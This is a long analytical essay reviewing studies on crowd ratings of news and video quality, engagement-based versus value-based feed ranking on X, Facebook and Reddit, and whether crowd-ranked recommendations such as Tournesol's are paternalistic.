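For *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019), the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked two groups of Americans, of 1,010 and 970 people, how well they knew 60 news websites and how much they trusted each one. Some sites belonged to mainstream outlets, some were extremely partisan and some published invented stories. Republicans trusted the mainstream outlets much less than Democrats did. But when the researchers gave the two parties equal weight,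 every mainstream outlet except one scored above every partisan or fake site. The balanced ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The crowd did much worse when the researchers left out ratings from people who did not know a site, because people tend to distrust unfamiliar sites. That distrust protects them from fake news sites, but it would also count against a careful new local newspaper.

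In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar, Pennycook and Rand studied single articles rather than sites, using 207 that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 laypeople gave ratings after seeing only headlines and opening lines. The professionals' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62. The average rating from a small, politically balanced group of laypeople correlated about as strongly with the professionals' average.

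This comparison is slightly generous to the crowd, because an average of three people contains less noise than one person's opinion. If r is the correlation between two equally good fact-checkers, a fourth one should correlate with the average of the other three at

r / √((1 + 2r) / 3)

which is 0.72 when r is 0.62. The crowd therefore came close to a professional without quite matching one, which is still impressive for people who had read a headline and a sentence or two.

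Later results are mixed. In *Moderating with the Mob* (2021), Godel and colleagues collected 12,883 evaluations of 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. Neither simple averages nor machine-learning models trained on the crowd's answers matched professional fact-checkers, and both worked best when they used only evaluations from politically knowledgeable raters. Arechar and colleagues (2023) had more success with COVID-19 headlines. They tested 34,286 people in 16 countries, and in every country the combined ratings separated true headlines from false ones with high accuracy.

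The people in these experiments rated whatever the researchers gave them, whereas volunteers on a platform choose what to rate. Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) found that users of Birdwatch, the early version of Community Notes, were harsher on posts by political opponents. The experiments also tested ratings of trust and accuracy, which can be roughly checked against professional judgements. Answers to Tournesol's default question can't be checked this way, so these results do not show how well a crowd can answer it.

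### When raters copy one another

Averaging works because people's mistakes partly cancel out, and they cancel less if people influence each other. Suppose each rater's score for a video is typically off by 20 points. If n people rate it and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average is typically off by

20 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If individual raters' errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and are independent, the average of 100 ratings has a standard error of 2 points. Even a correlation of 0.1 between raters' errors raises it to 6.6 points, and adding more raters cannot bring it below 6.3.

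In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor measured how much people copy earlier votes. On a social news site, they randomly gave some of 101,281 comments a fake upvote and others a fake downvote as soon as they appeared. The fake upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to add a real one, and raised final scores by 25% on average. The fake downvote had no lasting effect on scores, because other users corrected it.

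Salganik, Dodds and Watts studied the same problem with music in 2006. They let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs' names. The researchers divided the others among eight separate "worlds" and showed them how often people in their own world had downloaded each song. Popular songs became more dominant in these worlds, and a song could be a hit in one and a failure in another. Both effects grew when the site listed songs in order of downloads. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could do well or badly.

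A download shows what people tried and kept, not necessarily what they thought of it. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) measured attention and judgement separately. The study showed 585 Reddit users ten-post screenshots of the site's popular feed, rotated so that different people saw the same post in different positions. Half the design also varied whether upvote and comment counts were visible. Participants had two minutes to choose one to three posts they wanted to read more about. They then rated six of the posts on relevance, trustworthiness and quality, and repeated the task with two other feeds.

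Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that people would choose it by about 40%, although participants rarely mentioned position as a reason. Neither position nor visible votes significantly affected how good, relevant or trustworthy they thought the post was. This suggests that raters can judge posts independently, but every post had already reached Reddit's popular feed, so the vote counts may not have told participants much. The finding may not apply to the first upvotes on an obscure comment.

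A crowd ranking's effect on which items get attention may matter more than raters copying earlier scores. A video needs at least nine fully trusted approvers under Tournesol's low quantile, and one near the bottom of a feed may never get them. A platform can reduce copying by hiding an item's scores until a person has rated it, which should help, but it would also have to send raters to neglected items to even out their chances. Contributors who choose their own videos, as they do on Tournesol, won't reliably rate the neglected ones.

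### Choosing with a click and choosing in a survey

Even if a crowd judged quality perfectly, ranking by its judgements might produce a feed that nobody wants. The closest evidence comes from studies that compare what people engage with to what those same people ask to see.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter in February 2023. The study recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The second set controls for people who see angry tweets because they follow angry accounts. Participants read both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

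Twitter's algorithm selected more emotional and partisan tweets than the chronological feed showed, and more hostility towards the other political side. Participants also felt worse about that side after reading the algorithm's selection. They did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose, even though Twitter's own randomised experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm on. Readers reported more happiness, anger, anxiety and sadness after reading the ranked tweets, although Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall.

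The researchers then built a third timeline from the tweets that each person had said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly also more tweets that agreed with the reader's politics. People who ask for less abuse of their opponents may also be asking to hear less from them. Because this timeline was assembled from tweets participants had already rated, the researchers measured its contents and not the experience of using it for a month.

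*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) describes an experiment in which two algorithms recommended content to people. One recommended what people actually wanted to consume, and the other what they ideally wanted to consume. The paper gives the example of a reader who is tempted by a sensational opinion piece but would ideally read even-handed political reporting. People were less likely to take up the "ideal" recommendations and enjoyed them less, but they felt their time had been better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and to use it again.

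Whether people "prefer" such a feed therefore depends on what the researcher measures. People enjoy the tempting recommendations more in the moment, but are willing to pay more for those based on their own stated wishes. A company that sells subscriptions might reasonably look at willingness to pay. Tournesol, however, would give readers a score based on other people's wishes, and neither experiment tested whether readers would welcome that. A shared score would at least avoid giving each side more of its own politics, but if most raters came from one side, everybody could get more of that side's politics.

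### Users' values and X's feed

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looks more broadly at the gap between what people engage with and what they want on reflection. In September and October 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 basic values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, achievement and tradition. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from their feeds. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

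People tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The correlation between their own values and those in posts from the accounts they followed was 0.30. The correlation between their own values and those the algorithm promoted was −0.15, so the algorithm tended to favour values that users ranked low. This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In another sample, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. Users, however, thought the algorithm promoted values a little closer to their own than to the opposite.

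The algorithm promoted security, tradition and conformity to rules most, and demoted caring and dependability. The researchers seem to have compared every user's values with the same set of promoted values. If so, the negative correlation means that X's feed tends to promote values that many of its users rank low, not that the algorithm tailors each feed to promote that user's lowest-ranked values.

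Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Participants tended to like and repost content that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. If Democrats often reply in order to argue, and the algorithm counts a predicted reply far more than a like, it will keep showing them posts to argue with. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The researchers recorded 961 labelled actions by 149 people, and if replies made up the reported 6.8%, there were about 65 of them. The researchers say the mechanism still needs to be tested experimentally.

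News coverage simplified the result. Bonk's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) described the promoted content as ragebait, but the researchers measured values, not rage. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) states that users engage more with content they disagree with, which does not fit the paper's figures on likes and reposts.

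*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a separate audit, found that the For You feed contained 39% more toxic content and 32% more polarising content than the chronological feed. The increase in toxic content was 80% for left-leaning users, while right-leaning users saw no significant change. Compared with the chronological feed, the For You feed also showed left-leaning users over 22% more right-leaning content and right-leaning users 17% less left-leaning content. The audit attributes this to a general tilt in the algorithm towards right-leaning content, because such content gained among users of every kind.

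Both studies describe X before its latest changes. According to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), a Chinese news report, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had cut its recommendation of enraging posts by an order of magnitude after the study came out. X had not formally responded, so a new audit would be needed to confirm the cut.

Several of the same researchers have built a feed that follows users' stated values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) had a language model score posts for Schwartz's 19 values, then multiplied each score by a weight and sorted posts by the total. In the first experiment, with 141 people, the weights came from a questionnaire. In the second, with 250, participants set the weights themselves and watched their feed change. Each person then saw the value-ranked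 feed and X's original order side by side, without labels, and had to say which was which.

People could tell the feeds apart, though less easily when they had adjusted several values at once. The new order also differed greatly from the old one. Across 188 feeds, Kendall's τ averaged 0.06, on a scale where 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other. At 0.06, two randomly chosen posts kept their order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the feed had been shuffled at random.

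A person who asks for a feed with more humility and less pleasure may easily recognise that feed and still not want to read it. Epstein warned in Stanford HAI's article that ranking by stated values could produce feeds that mostly echo personal tastes. Crowd judgements avoid that danger by bringing in other people, but they give viewers less reason to expect that the feed will match what they asked for.

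### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A feed may also change its users, whatever they say about it. In an experiment published in *Nature*, switching on X's algorithmic feed moved users' political opinions to the right, and switching it off did not move them back (Dolan, 2026, *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*). But earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no detectable effect on polarisation from removing reshared posts, reducing like-minded sources or restoring chronological order.

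The largest test of alternative rankings so far is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Jonathan Stray and a large team reported in 2026. The team invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms, had expert judges assess them, and tested three of the submissions plus two algorithms of its own. A browser extension changed participants' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, from September 2024 to February 2025, through an American presidential election and its aftermath. The final sample was 9,386 people who had kept the extension for at least a week. Participants used their normal accounts and did not choose their ranking. A control group kept the platforms' own order.

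The five algorithms, which the paper calls rankers, worked as follows:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved posts and comments up if software detected qualities such as compassion, curiosity, reasoning or respect in them.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same, and also moved items down for insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar features.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that cut across party stereotypes, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
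- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts on political or social issues with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, chosen to match the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, how much more warmly people feel about their own party's supporters than about the other's. The researchers measured it with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 and a question about having friends from each party. With all five rankers combined, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On the thermometer, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. Participants felt slightly warmer towards the other party's supporters and slightly cooler towards their own.

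That is a small change, but it is equivalent to undoing two and a half years of growth in American polarisation, which has risen by only about 0.6 degrees a year. The statistical evidence is modest. The combined index passed the usual 5% test, but the thermometer alone did not. The team had also registered ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the rankers had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one passing a 5% test. In the result's favour, all five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, and an earlier ten-day experiment on X found a reduction of 2.1 degrees.

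The table shows each ranker's effect compared with the control group. Polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
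| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |

"Reported experience" combines answers about whether users had recently learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, or seen something upsetting or bad for the world. It got slightly worse overall, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. News can be depressing, and these rankers also showed people posts from accounts they had not chosen to follow. The ranker with the largest estimated reduction in polarisation also had the largest estimated decline in reported experience, so it is unclear whether the change was worth it for users.

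The rankers had no detectable effect on wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. The estimated effect on wellbeing was −0.003 standard deviations, precise enough to rule out an average change of more than about 0.04 in either direction. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. News knowledge fell by 0.15 standard deviations among participants who were not Democrats, but this is one of many subgroup comparisons and could easily be due to chance.

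The effect on engagement differed by platform. Averaged over all rankers, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The increase on X counts against the theory that any change to an engagement-based ranking must reduce the time people spend on the platform. X may not have been very good at maximising time on its site. These figures cover only desktop use, and the average participant spent only about three minutes a day on X that way.

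The main result also seems to depend on X's users. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the experiment, the estimated fall in polarisation shrank to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. The rankers may work mainly on X, or the smaller sample may just have been too noisy, since the exclusion removed nearly half of the data.

Some features of the experiment probably made the effects smaller than they would be if a platform adopted the rankers. The extension could not change what people saw on their phones, and their friends still used the old feeds. Writers and politicians had no reason to post differently for a few thousand volunteers. But people willing to install such an extension for a few dollars, and keep it, may differ from the average user. About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

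### A language model in place of raters

Diverse Approval ranks posts in a feed by estimates of how much both Republicans and Democrats would approve of them. Its designers mention Community Notes as a use of the same idea, but no Republicans or Democrats rated the posts for Diverse Approval. The designers had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, estimate from each post's text how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average member of each party would find it, on a scale from 1 to 5. A post qualified if it scored at least 3 for both parties, and the lower score determined its priority. The team found that the software that identified political posts was 89.3% accurate, but they did not systematically validate the approval scores.

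The ranker's disappointing result therefore has several possible explanations. Real bridging may do little for polarisation, or the model may have predicted poorly what people would approve of. The ranker may also have had too little time, since it started on X and Reddit a month before the election and on Facebook only two weeks before. Or it may have worked better than it seemed, since the experiment cannot rule out a reduction in polarisation of up to 0.046 standard deviations, as large as the effect of the most successful ranker.

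It was also the only ranker that reduced time on X, by half a minute out of about three. Replacing posts from familiar accounts does not explain this on its own, because Challenging Stereotypes also replaced them and people spent longer on X. People may have found posts that offend neither party dull, but the experiment does not show whether they did.

Asking a model about an "average" Republican also discards information that aggregation rules need. Suppose all Republicans would rate one post 3 out of 5, while half would rate another post 5 and the other half would rate it 1. Both posts average 3 and could qualify for Diverse Approval, but Tournesol's low quantile would put the second much lower. Community Notes would estimate from the ratings which people tend to disagree, whereas the ranker was designed on the assumption that the important division was between two parties.

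Human raters arrive late, ignore most items, form factions and sometimes lie. Diverse Approval used a model instead, so it could score every post it collected within hours. Community Notes, by contrast, leaves many notes unpublished for lack of ratings, and Tournesol has had too little data since it began. The Diverse Approval experiment did not test whether enough people would rate posts quickly enough to fill a feed, or what would happen once campaigners tried to influence the ratings. Writers could also manipulate a model's scores by learning which phrases it treats as signs of moderation.

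There is better evidence that language models can describe what a post contains than that they can predict whether strangers would approve of it. Milli and colleagues asked both readers and GPT-4 to judge the emotion, political leaning and hostility in tweets, and got broadly the same results from each. Someone could cheaply test the model's predictions of approval by asking a few hundred Republicans and Democrats to rate a sample of the posts and comparing their answers with the model's.

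The other rankers did not use crowd judgements of quality either. The two Uprank rankers used software that Jigsaw, a Google unit, had trained on human labels for nearly 12,000 online comments, but the labellers identified features such as curiosity or insult and did not judge what deserved an audience. Add News used reliability ratings from two companies, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, to select its news outlets. Pennycook and Rand's results suggest that a politically balanced crowd might have chosen a similar list. A natural next experiment would be to use such a crowd's ratings in Add News, which already seems to work, and change nothing else.

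### What Tournesol does to its viewers

In their 2021 and 2024 papers, Hoang and colleagues reported no measurements of how Tournesol's recommendations affect viewers, including whether viewers learn more, enjoy the recommendations, regret less of their time or hold more accurate beliefs. No later trial appears to have measured these effects.

Tournesol would struggle to run a randomised trial on its existing audience. If all 1,707 users of the Firefox extension took part and a randomly chosen half switched it off, a simple survey at the end could reliably detect only effects of about 0.14 standard deviations or more. That is five times the change in polarisation in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. These users have also sought out the recommendations, so their reactions would be weak evidence of how viewers who had never heard of Tournesol would respond.

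A better trial would recruit ordinary YouTube users and change their home pages, as Stray's team did with feeds on other sites. One group could keep its usual recommendations, another could see some of Tournesol's top videos, and a third could see the same number of popular videos on similar subjects, none of them chosen by Tournesol's raters. The third group is needed because educational videos might please or bore people regardless of who picked them. Researchers could ask viewers that day whether they enjoyed the videos, and a month later whether they were glad to have watched them and what they remembered.

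## Is it paternalistic?

Such a trial might find that viewers learned more from Tournesol's choices and were glad, a month later, to have watched them. Some viewers could still object that nobody had asked them. People who complain of paternalism often accept that the other person meant well, and sometimes that the other person was right, but they object that somebody else made a decision that was theirs to make.

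### Who makes the charge

No prominent critic seems to have accused Tournesol of paternalism, but the charge comes up in debates about similar systems. Philosophers have argued about Click-Gap, a change Facebook made to its News Feed in April 2019 to slow the spread of false news. Click-Gap compares how many clicks each website gets from Facebook with how many it gets from elsewhere. If a site depends unusually heavily on Facebook for its visitors, posts that link to it move down the feed.

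The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham classed Click-Gap as paternalism because, in their view, Facebook imposed it to make users better informed, whatever those users wanted. They still thought it was justified, and that policies like it should be "a perennial part of the internet information environment". Donohue's reply, *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users* (2023), rejects both the label and the idea that technology companies may treat their users paternalistically.

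*Position* (2026), which calls for language models that serve users' well-being, discusses the objection that such models would embed contested values and invite paternalism. It concedes that letting people opt in does not fully answer the objection, because defaults, labels and interface design can still steer them. Critics also make the charge against rankings that follow people's clicks rather than override them. The Mozilla Foundation, for example, describes YouTube's existing system as a "paternalistic platform that makes choices on their behalf".

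### Dworkin's three conditions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes that someone acts paternalistically towards a person if the action meets three conditions:

- **Interference.** It interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy.
- **No consent.** The person has not consented to it.
- **Own good.** The actor does it only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare, or promote the person's interests, values or good.

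A person who doesn't know what is going on has not consented to it, so the consent condition can be met even if nobody objects. The word "only" makes the last condition hard to meet, and Dworkin wonders whether it is too strong, since people often act for several reasons at once.

Interference is the hardest of the three to define. Threats and lies clearly count. It is less clear whether a wife interferes with her suicidal husband's autonomy by hiding her sleeping pills. In another of Dworkin's examples, a father doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. The child had no legal claim to the money, so the father does not seem to have interfered with the child's liberty.

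Ranking looks more like the inheritance than a threat, because nobody has a right to find a particular video at the top of their home page, and a video that moves down is still on the site. But people mostly choose from what they see. Ranking more easily meets the broader condition used in *Internal and External Paternalism*, which also covers interference with a person's decision-making.

### Four cases

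Someone who installs Tournesol's browser extension consents to its recommendations and can remove it at any time, so it doesn't interfere with her liberty. The ranking is therefore not paternalistic, even if she installed it to improve herself and dislikes half of what it suggests. The answer changes if someone else installs it. A husband who adds it to the family computer to wean his wife off celebrity gossip acts for her own good and without her consent. As in the case of the sleeping pills, it is unclear whether he also interferes with her autonomy.

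Suppose YouTube used Tournesol's scores to rank everybody's home page and provided a switch to turn them off. Viewers who never touch the switch have not consented, since they may not know that anything has changed. But the ranking hardly interferes with their liberty if they can find the switch and restore the old one with a click. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a hidden influence limits a person's autonomy if, on learning of it, she would reject it and it would stop working. A viewer who would have turned the scores off at once if told about them could make this complaint.

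If the viewer cannot switch the ranking off, the case that it interferes with her is stronger. She can still search for videos, but not for one she has never heard of, and she can refuse the ranking only by leaving. Accepting YouTube's terms of service is weak consent when the people and videos she wants are not available elsewhere. If YouTube also acted only for her good, this default would meet all three conditions for paternalism, at least on the broader reading of interference.

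Probably no one would impose Tournesol's scores for that reason alone. The Tournesol Association describes its aim as "algorithms serving the general interest". VentureBeat reported that Hoang wanted a safer, more "benevolent" alternative to YouTube's recommendations, but that could mean benevolent towards viewers, the public or both. Raters' motives vary too. One person may promote the video on recognising a stroke for the viewer's sake, and another for the sake of someone the viewer might help. YouTube would also be thinking about advertisers.

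A ranking can also follow the viewer's own stated wishes instead of a crowd's judgements. If a man asks for less football and gets less football, he has consented and nobody has overruled him. But suppose he makes the request in January and wants to follow a tournament in June. If he can cancel the request, there is still no paternalism. If the system holds him to it, the ranking rests only on his earlier consent.

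Some people want a system to hold them to their earlier wishes. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Though they were not paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. A ranking that worked against its user's impulses in this way would not be paternalistic, because the user would have asked for it.

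| Case | Interference | No consent | Only for the viewer's own good | Meets all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension the viewer installs | No | No | Possibly | No |
| Default with a switch | Only if the switch is hard to find | Yes | Possibly | Rarely |
| Default with no exit | Yes, on the broader reading | Yes | Possibly | Yes, if the operator has no other aim |
| Viewer's own stated wishes | No, if the viewer can change them | No | Possibly | No |

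### Nudges

Many people would still call the default with a switch paternalistic. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word in this looser sense. They define a nudge as any feature of the way choices are presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. Examples include putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria and enrolling staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein call their approach "libertarian paternalism" because it steers people towards what they themselves consider good while leaving all their options open.

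A default ranking is clearly a nudge, because people in the Reddit study were less likely to choose a post when it appeared further down. But a ranking by crowd judgement may not steer viewers towards their own goals. If the nurse who restores harpsichords wants to rest this evening, a video on strokes does not help her, however highly the raters think of it. The ranking then nudges her towards the raters' idea of the public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such nudges, like putting up pictures of starving children to encourage donations to Oxfam, are not paternalistic even in Thaler and Sunstein's sense.

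The encyclopedia entry also objects to the looser sense of "paternalism". A warning on a cigarette packet does not interfere with smokers' liberty, so if it counts as paternalism, the word means little more than benevolence.

Other critics worry more about how nudges work than about whether to call them paternalistic. Some nudges escape notice. In one experiment, a painting of a pair of eyes above an office coffee pot made people pay for their coffee more often, though most of the workers asked had not noticed the painting or had not connected it with paying. Other nudges exploit poor reasoning, such as choosing a food because of its position on a shelf.

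The complaint about poor reasoning seems weaker for a feed than for a cafeteria. A high place in a ranking is some evidence that a video is worth watching, if the viewer knows what the ranking measures and trusts it. The complaint about hidden influence is stronger. A viewer may assume that the top video is the one she is most likely to enjoy, when it is the one that strangers think more people should see. A short label could correct this and might not make the ranking less effective. In a study of end-of-life care, a default had just as much influence when people learned that somebody had chosen it because it usually works. Choosing treatment is very different from choosing videos, but platforms could easily run the same test.

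Some critics say that even well-meant nudges are manipulative. Whether people agree seems to depend partly on their politics. In experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum in 2015, left-wing respondents mostly supported nudges illustrated with a liberal cause and opposed those illustrated with a conservative one, while right-wing respondents did the reverse. A viewer who calls a crowd ranking manipulative should therefore consider whether she would mind it as much if the raters shared her politics.

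### Epistemic paternalism

The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the term "epistemic paternalism" in 1991 for controlling the information that reaches people so that they form more accurate beliefs. For example, a judge may keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury because jurors might give it too much weight. *A Puzzle of Epistemic Paternalism* summarises Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's later definition as interfering in people's inquiries, without consulting them, to improve what they know or believe.

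This fits Tournesol's "reliable and not misleading" criterion much better than its others. If YouTube used scores on that criterion to decide what people see when they look into vaccines, it would be interfering in an inquiry to make their beliefs more accurate. It would not be doing that if it moved a harpsichord lesson down the page because few people need it. The lesson is accurate, and the nurse is not inquiring into anything on a Sunday evening.

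Rubel, Castro and Pham go further by dropping the interference condition. On their definition, a company is epistemically paternalistic if it acts regardless of what it believes people want, and does so just because it thinks they will end up better informed. A default that people can't turn off could easily meet this definition, but one they can turn off probably would not, because the option lets the company respond to their wishes.

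Donohue thinks the broader definition of paternalism that Rubel, Castro and Pham adopt is too broad. Suppose a driver stops at a red light only because the pedestrian in front of the car will be better off alive, without caring what the pedestrian would prefer. Under this definition, the driver has acted paternalistically.

Donohue also objects to making motives so important. If an ethics committee wanted its company to reduce misinformation without being paternalistic, the easiest way would be for the company to stop caring about its users, or to make sure that it also expected to profit. Facebook very likely had commercial reasons for Click-Gap too, in which case Click-Gap does not meet the definition anyway. It would be odd to criticise a company for caring about its users but excuse it because it also expected to profit.

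Donohue thinks people are bothered by paternalism because somebody makes a decision that belongs to somebody else. A mother can insist that her son wear a coat in freezing weather, but it seems controlling to insist that the coat be blue, whether she does so for his benefit or because she likes blue. So it matters who is entitled to decide the order of a feed. Donohue believes that this decision belongs partly to users, partly to society and partly to the company. Users' share in the decision does not automatically give each of them a right to opt out, because a measure against misinformation might fail if the people who spread it could switch it off.

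Donohue seems right that a good motive should not count against a company. But the reason for a ranking affects what its defenders have to show. Defenders who say it is for the viewer's own good must explain why they know better than she does. If they say it protects other people, her opinion of her own good matters much less, but they need evidence that those people are at risk.

### What people want on reflection

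One defence of crowd rankings is that people want better feeds than their clicks suggest, so a ranking that ignores their clicks may respect their wishes. This relies on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires, which Brown applies to social media. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another clip, while a second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want another clip. Frankfurt's example is an addict who hates his addiction and feels like a bystander to the forces that move him. A recommender that learns only from behaviour will cater to the desires people act on, even those they wish they didn't have.

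Brown shows how little a recommender can learn from behaviour alone. Suppose a man scrolls past one video and stops on the next for 12 seconds. The recommender records the same 12 seconds whatever his reason for stopping. He may like such videos and want more of them. The video may only have caught his eye, in which case he might have no preference between the two, prefer the one he skipped, or want something else. He may have hated it and watched anyway, or stopped scrolling because his wife started talking to him.

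Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that this problem has a cause beyond companies' incentives. Even a platform that sincerely wanted its users to be happy would go wrong if it inferred what they want from what they do. In their model, people's preferences are inconsistent. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, users' behaviour and the benefit they get both depend on the content's "span" (roughly how long it stays worthwhile), its "moreishness" (how strongly it tempts people to carry on regardless) and its value compared with the other things they could be doing.

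A simplified example shows how these can differ. Suppose each of the first five videos in a session gives a viewer 2 units of benefit, and later ones give her nothing. She could get 1 unit by spending the time each video takes on something else. If she stops after five, she is 5 units better off than if she had not opened the app. But after the fifth video and each later one, she has a probability p of impulsively watching another. On average, she watches p/(1 − p) extra videos, and each leaves her 1 unit worse off.

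| Chance of watching another | Average videos watched | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

A platform that counts videos would choose the last row, although this viewer would have been better off leaving the app closed.

The model gives a good reason to distrust clicks, but it does not show what any particular viewer wants instead. Another person might watch 14 videos because she enjoys all of them. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Nobody can observe those choices directly, so somebody has to establish what they would be.

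The viewer is the obvious person to ask, and Brown concludes that a recommender designed to help people be themselves could hardly avoid doing so. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) proposes a recommender that favours enriching content over tempting content but imposes no moral constraints beyond users' own underlying preferences. It suggests that users might choose at the start between this system and one based on engagement. That choice would make the system much like an extension the viewer installs.

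Tournesol relies on other people's ratings. Hoang and colleagues use "volitions" to mean second-order preferences, or "what we would prefer to prefer". Even if they find a reliable way to detect which ratings express volitions, these will be the raters' volitions about what should be widely recommended. The nurse may decide after long and careful thought that she wants to spend her Sunday evenings on harpsichords, while raters who have thought just as carefully may decide that everyone should learn to recognise a stroke. The defence from reflective preferences justifies giving her the stroke video only if she would agree with the raters.

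Defenders of Tournesol-style systems answer the suspicion that "reflection" always favours documentaries by saying that people who still want fast food after thinking it over should have it. This is the right principle, and it rules out what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls strong paternalism, which overrides a person's goals because they seem mistaken. Weak paternalism interferes only with means that would defeat a person's own goals, for example by making someone wear a seat belt when they care more about safety than convenience.

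However, a shared score does not put the principle into practice. Because Tournesol uses a low quantile of raters' scores, a quarter of the raters can keep videos they consider junk from being recommended to anyone. Viewers on Tournesol's website can give more weight to "entertaining and relaxing", but that would not help people on another site that used only the default score.

It is also hard to say when a person has reflected enough. If an operator treats every choice of low-quality content as a sign that the viewer has not reflected enough, no viewer can prove the operator wrong. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that anyone who claims to know what people's "real" selves want can use that claim to ignore what people say they want. The best protection is to let the viewer decide when she has reflected enough.

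Even the viewer's considered answer can be incomplete. Brown cites psychological research suggesting that people form some preferences only when asked about them, so a survey may create part of what it measures. People can also learn about themselves from a feed based on their behaviour. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. She might not have mentioned an interest in these in an earlier questionnaire. Such inferences can mislead, since a feed may reflect where somebody lives and not what they do. But a ranking based only on what strangers consider useful would be unlikely to offer such discoveries.

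Fixing preferences in place would not respect people either. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that users often consent to a recommender changing their tastes. Someone who doesn't yet enjoy opera but would like to may want a feed that gradually wins them over. The paper proposes that recommenders learn such "meta-preferences", people's preferences about how their preferences should change.

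### Benefit to other people

Another defence is that a crowd ranking is not meant for the viewer's own good. Dworkin's earlier essay, also called *Paternalism*, starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that society may interfere with a person's liberty only to protect others, and not for that person's own good. If a platform demotes a false vaccine claim to protect the people its viewers live with, it does not meet the own-good condition, so the ranking is not paternalistic even if viewers cannot switch it off.

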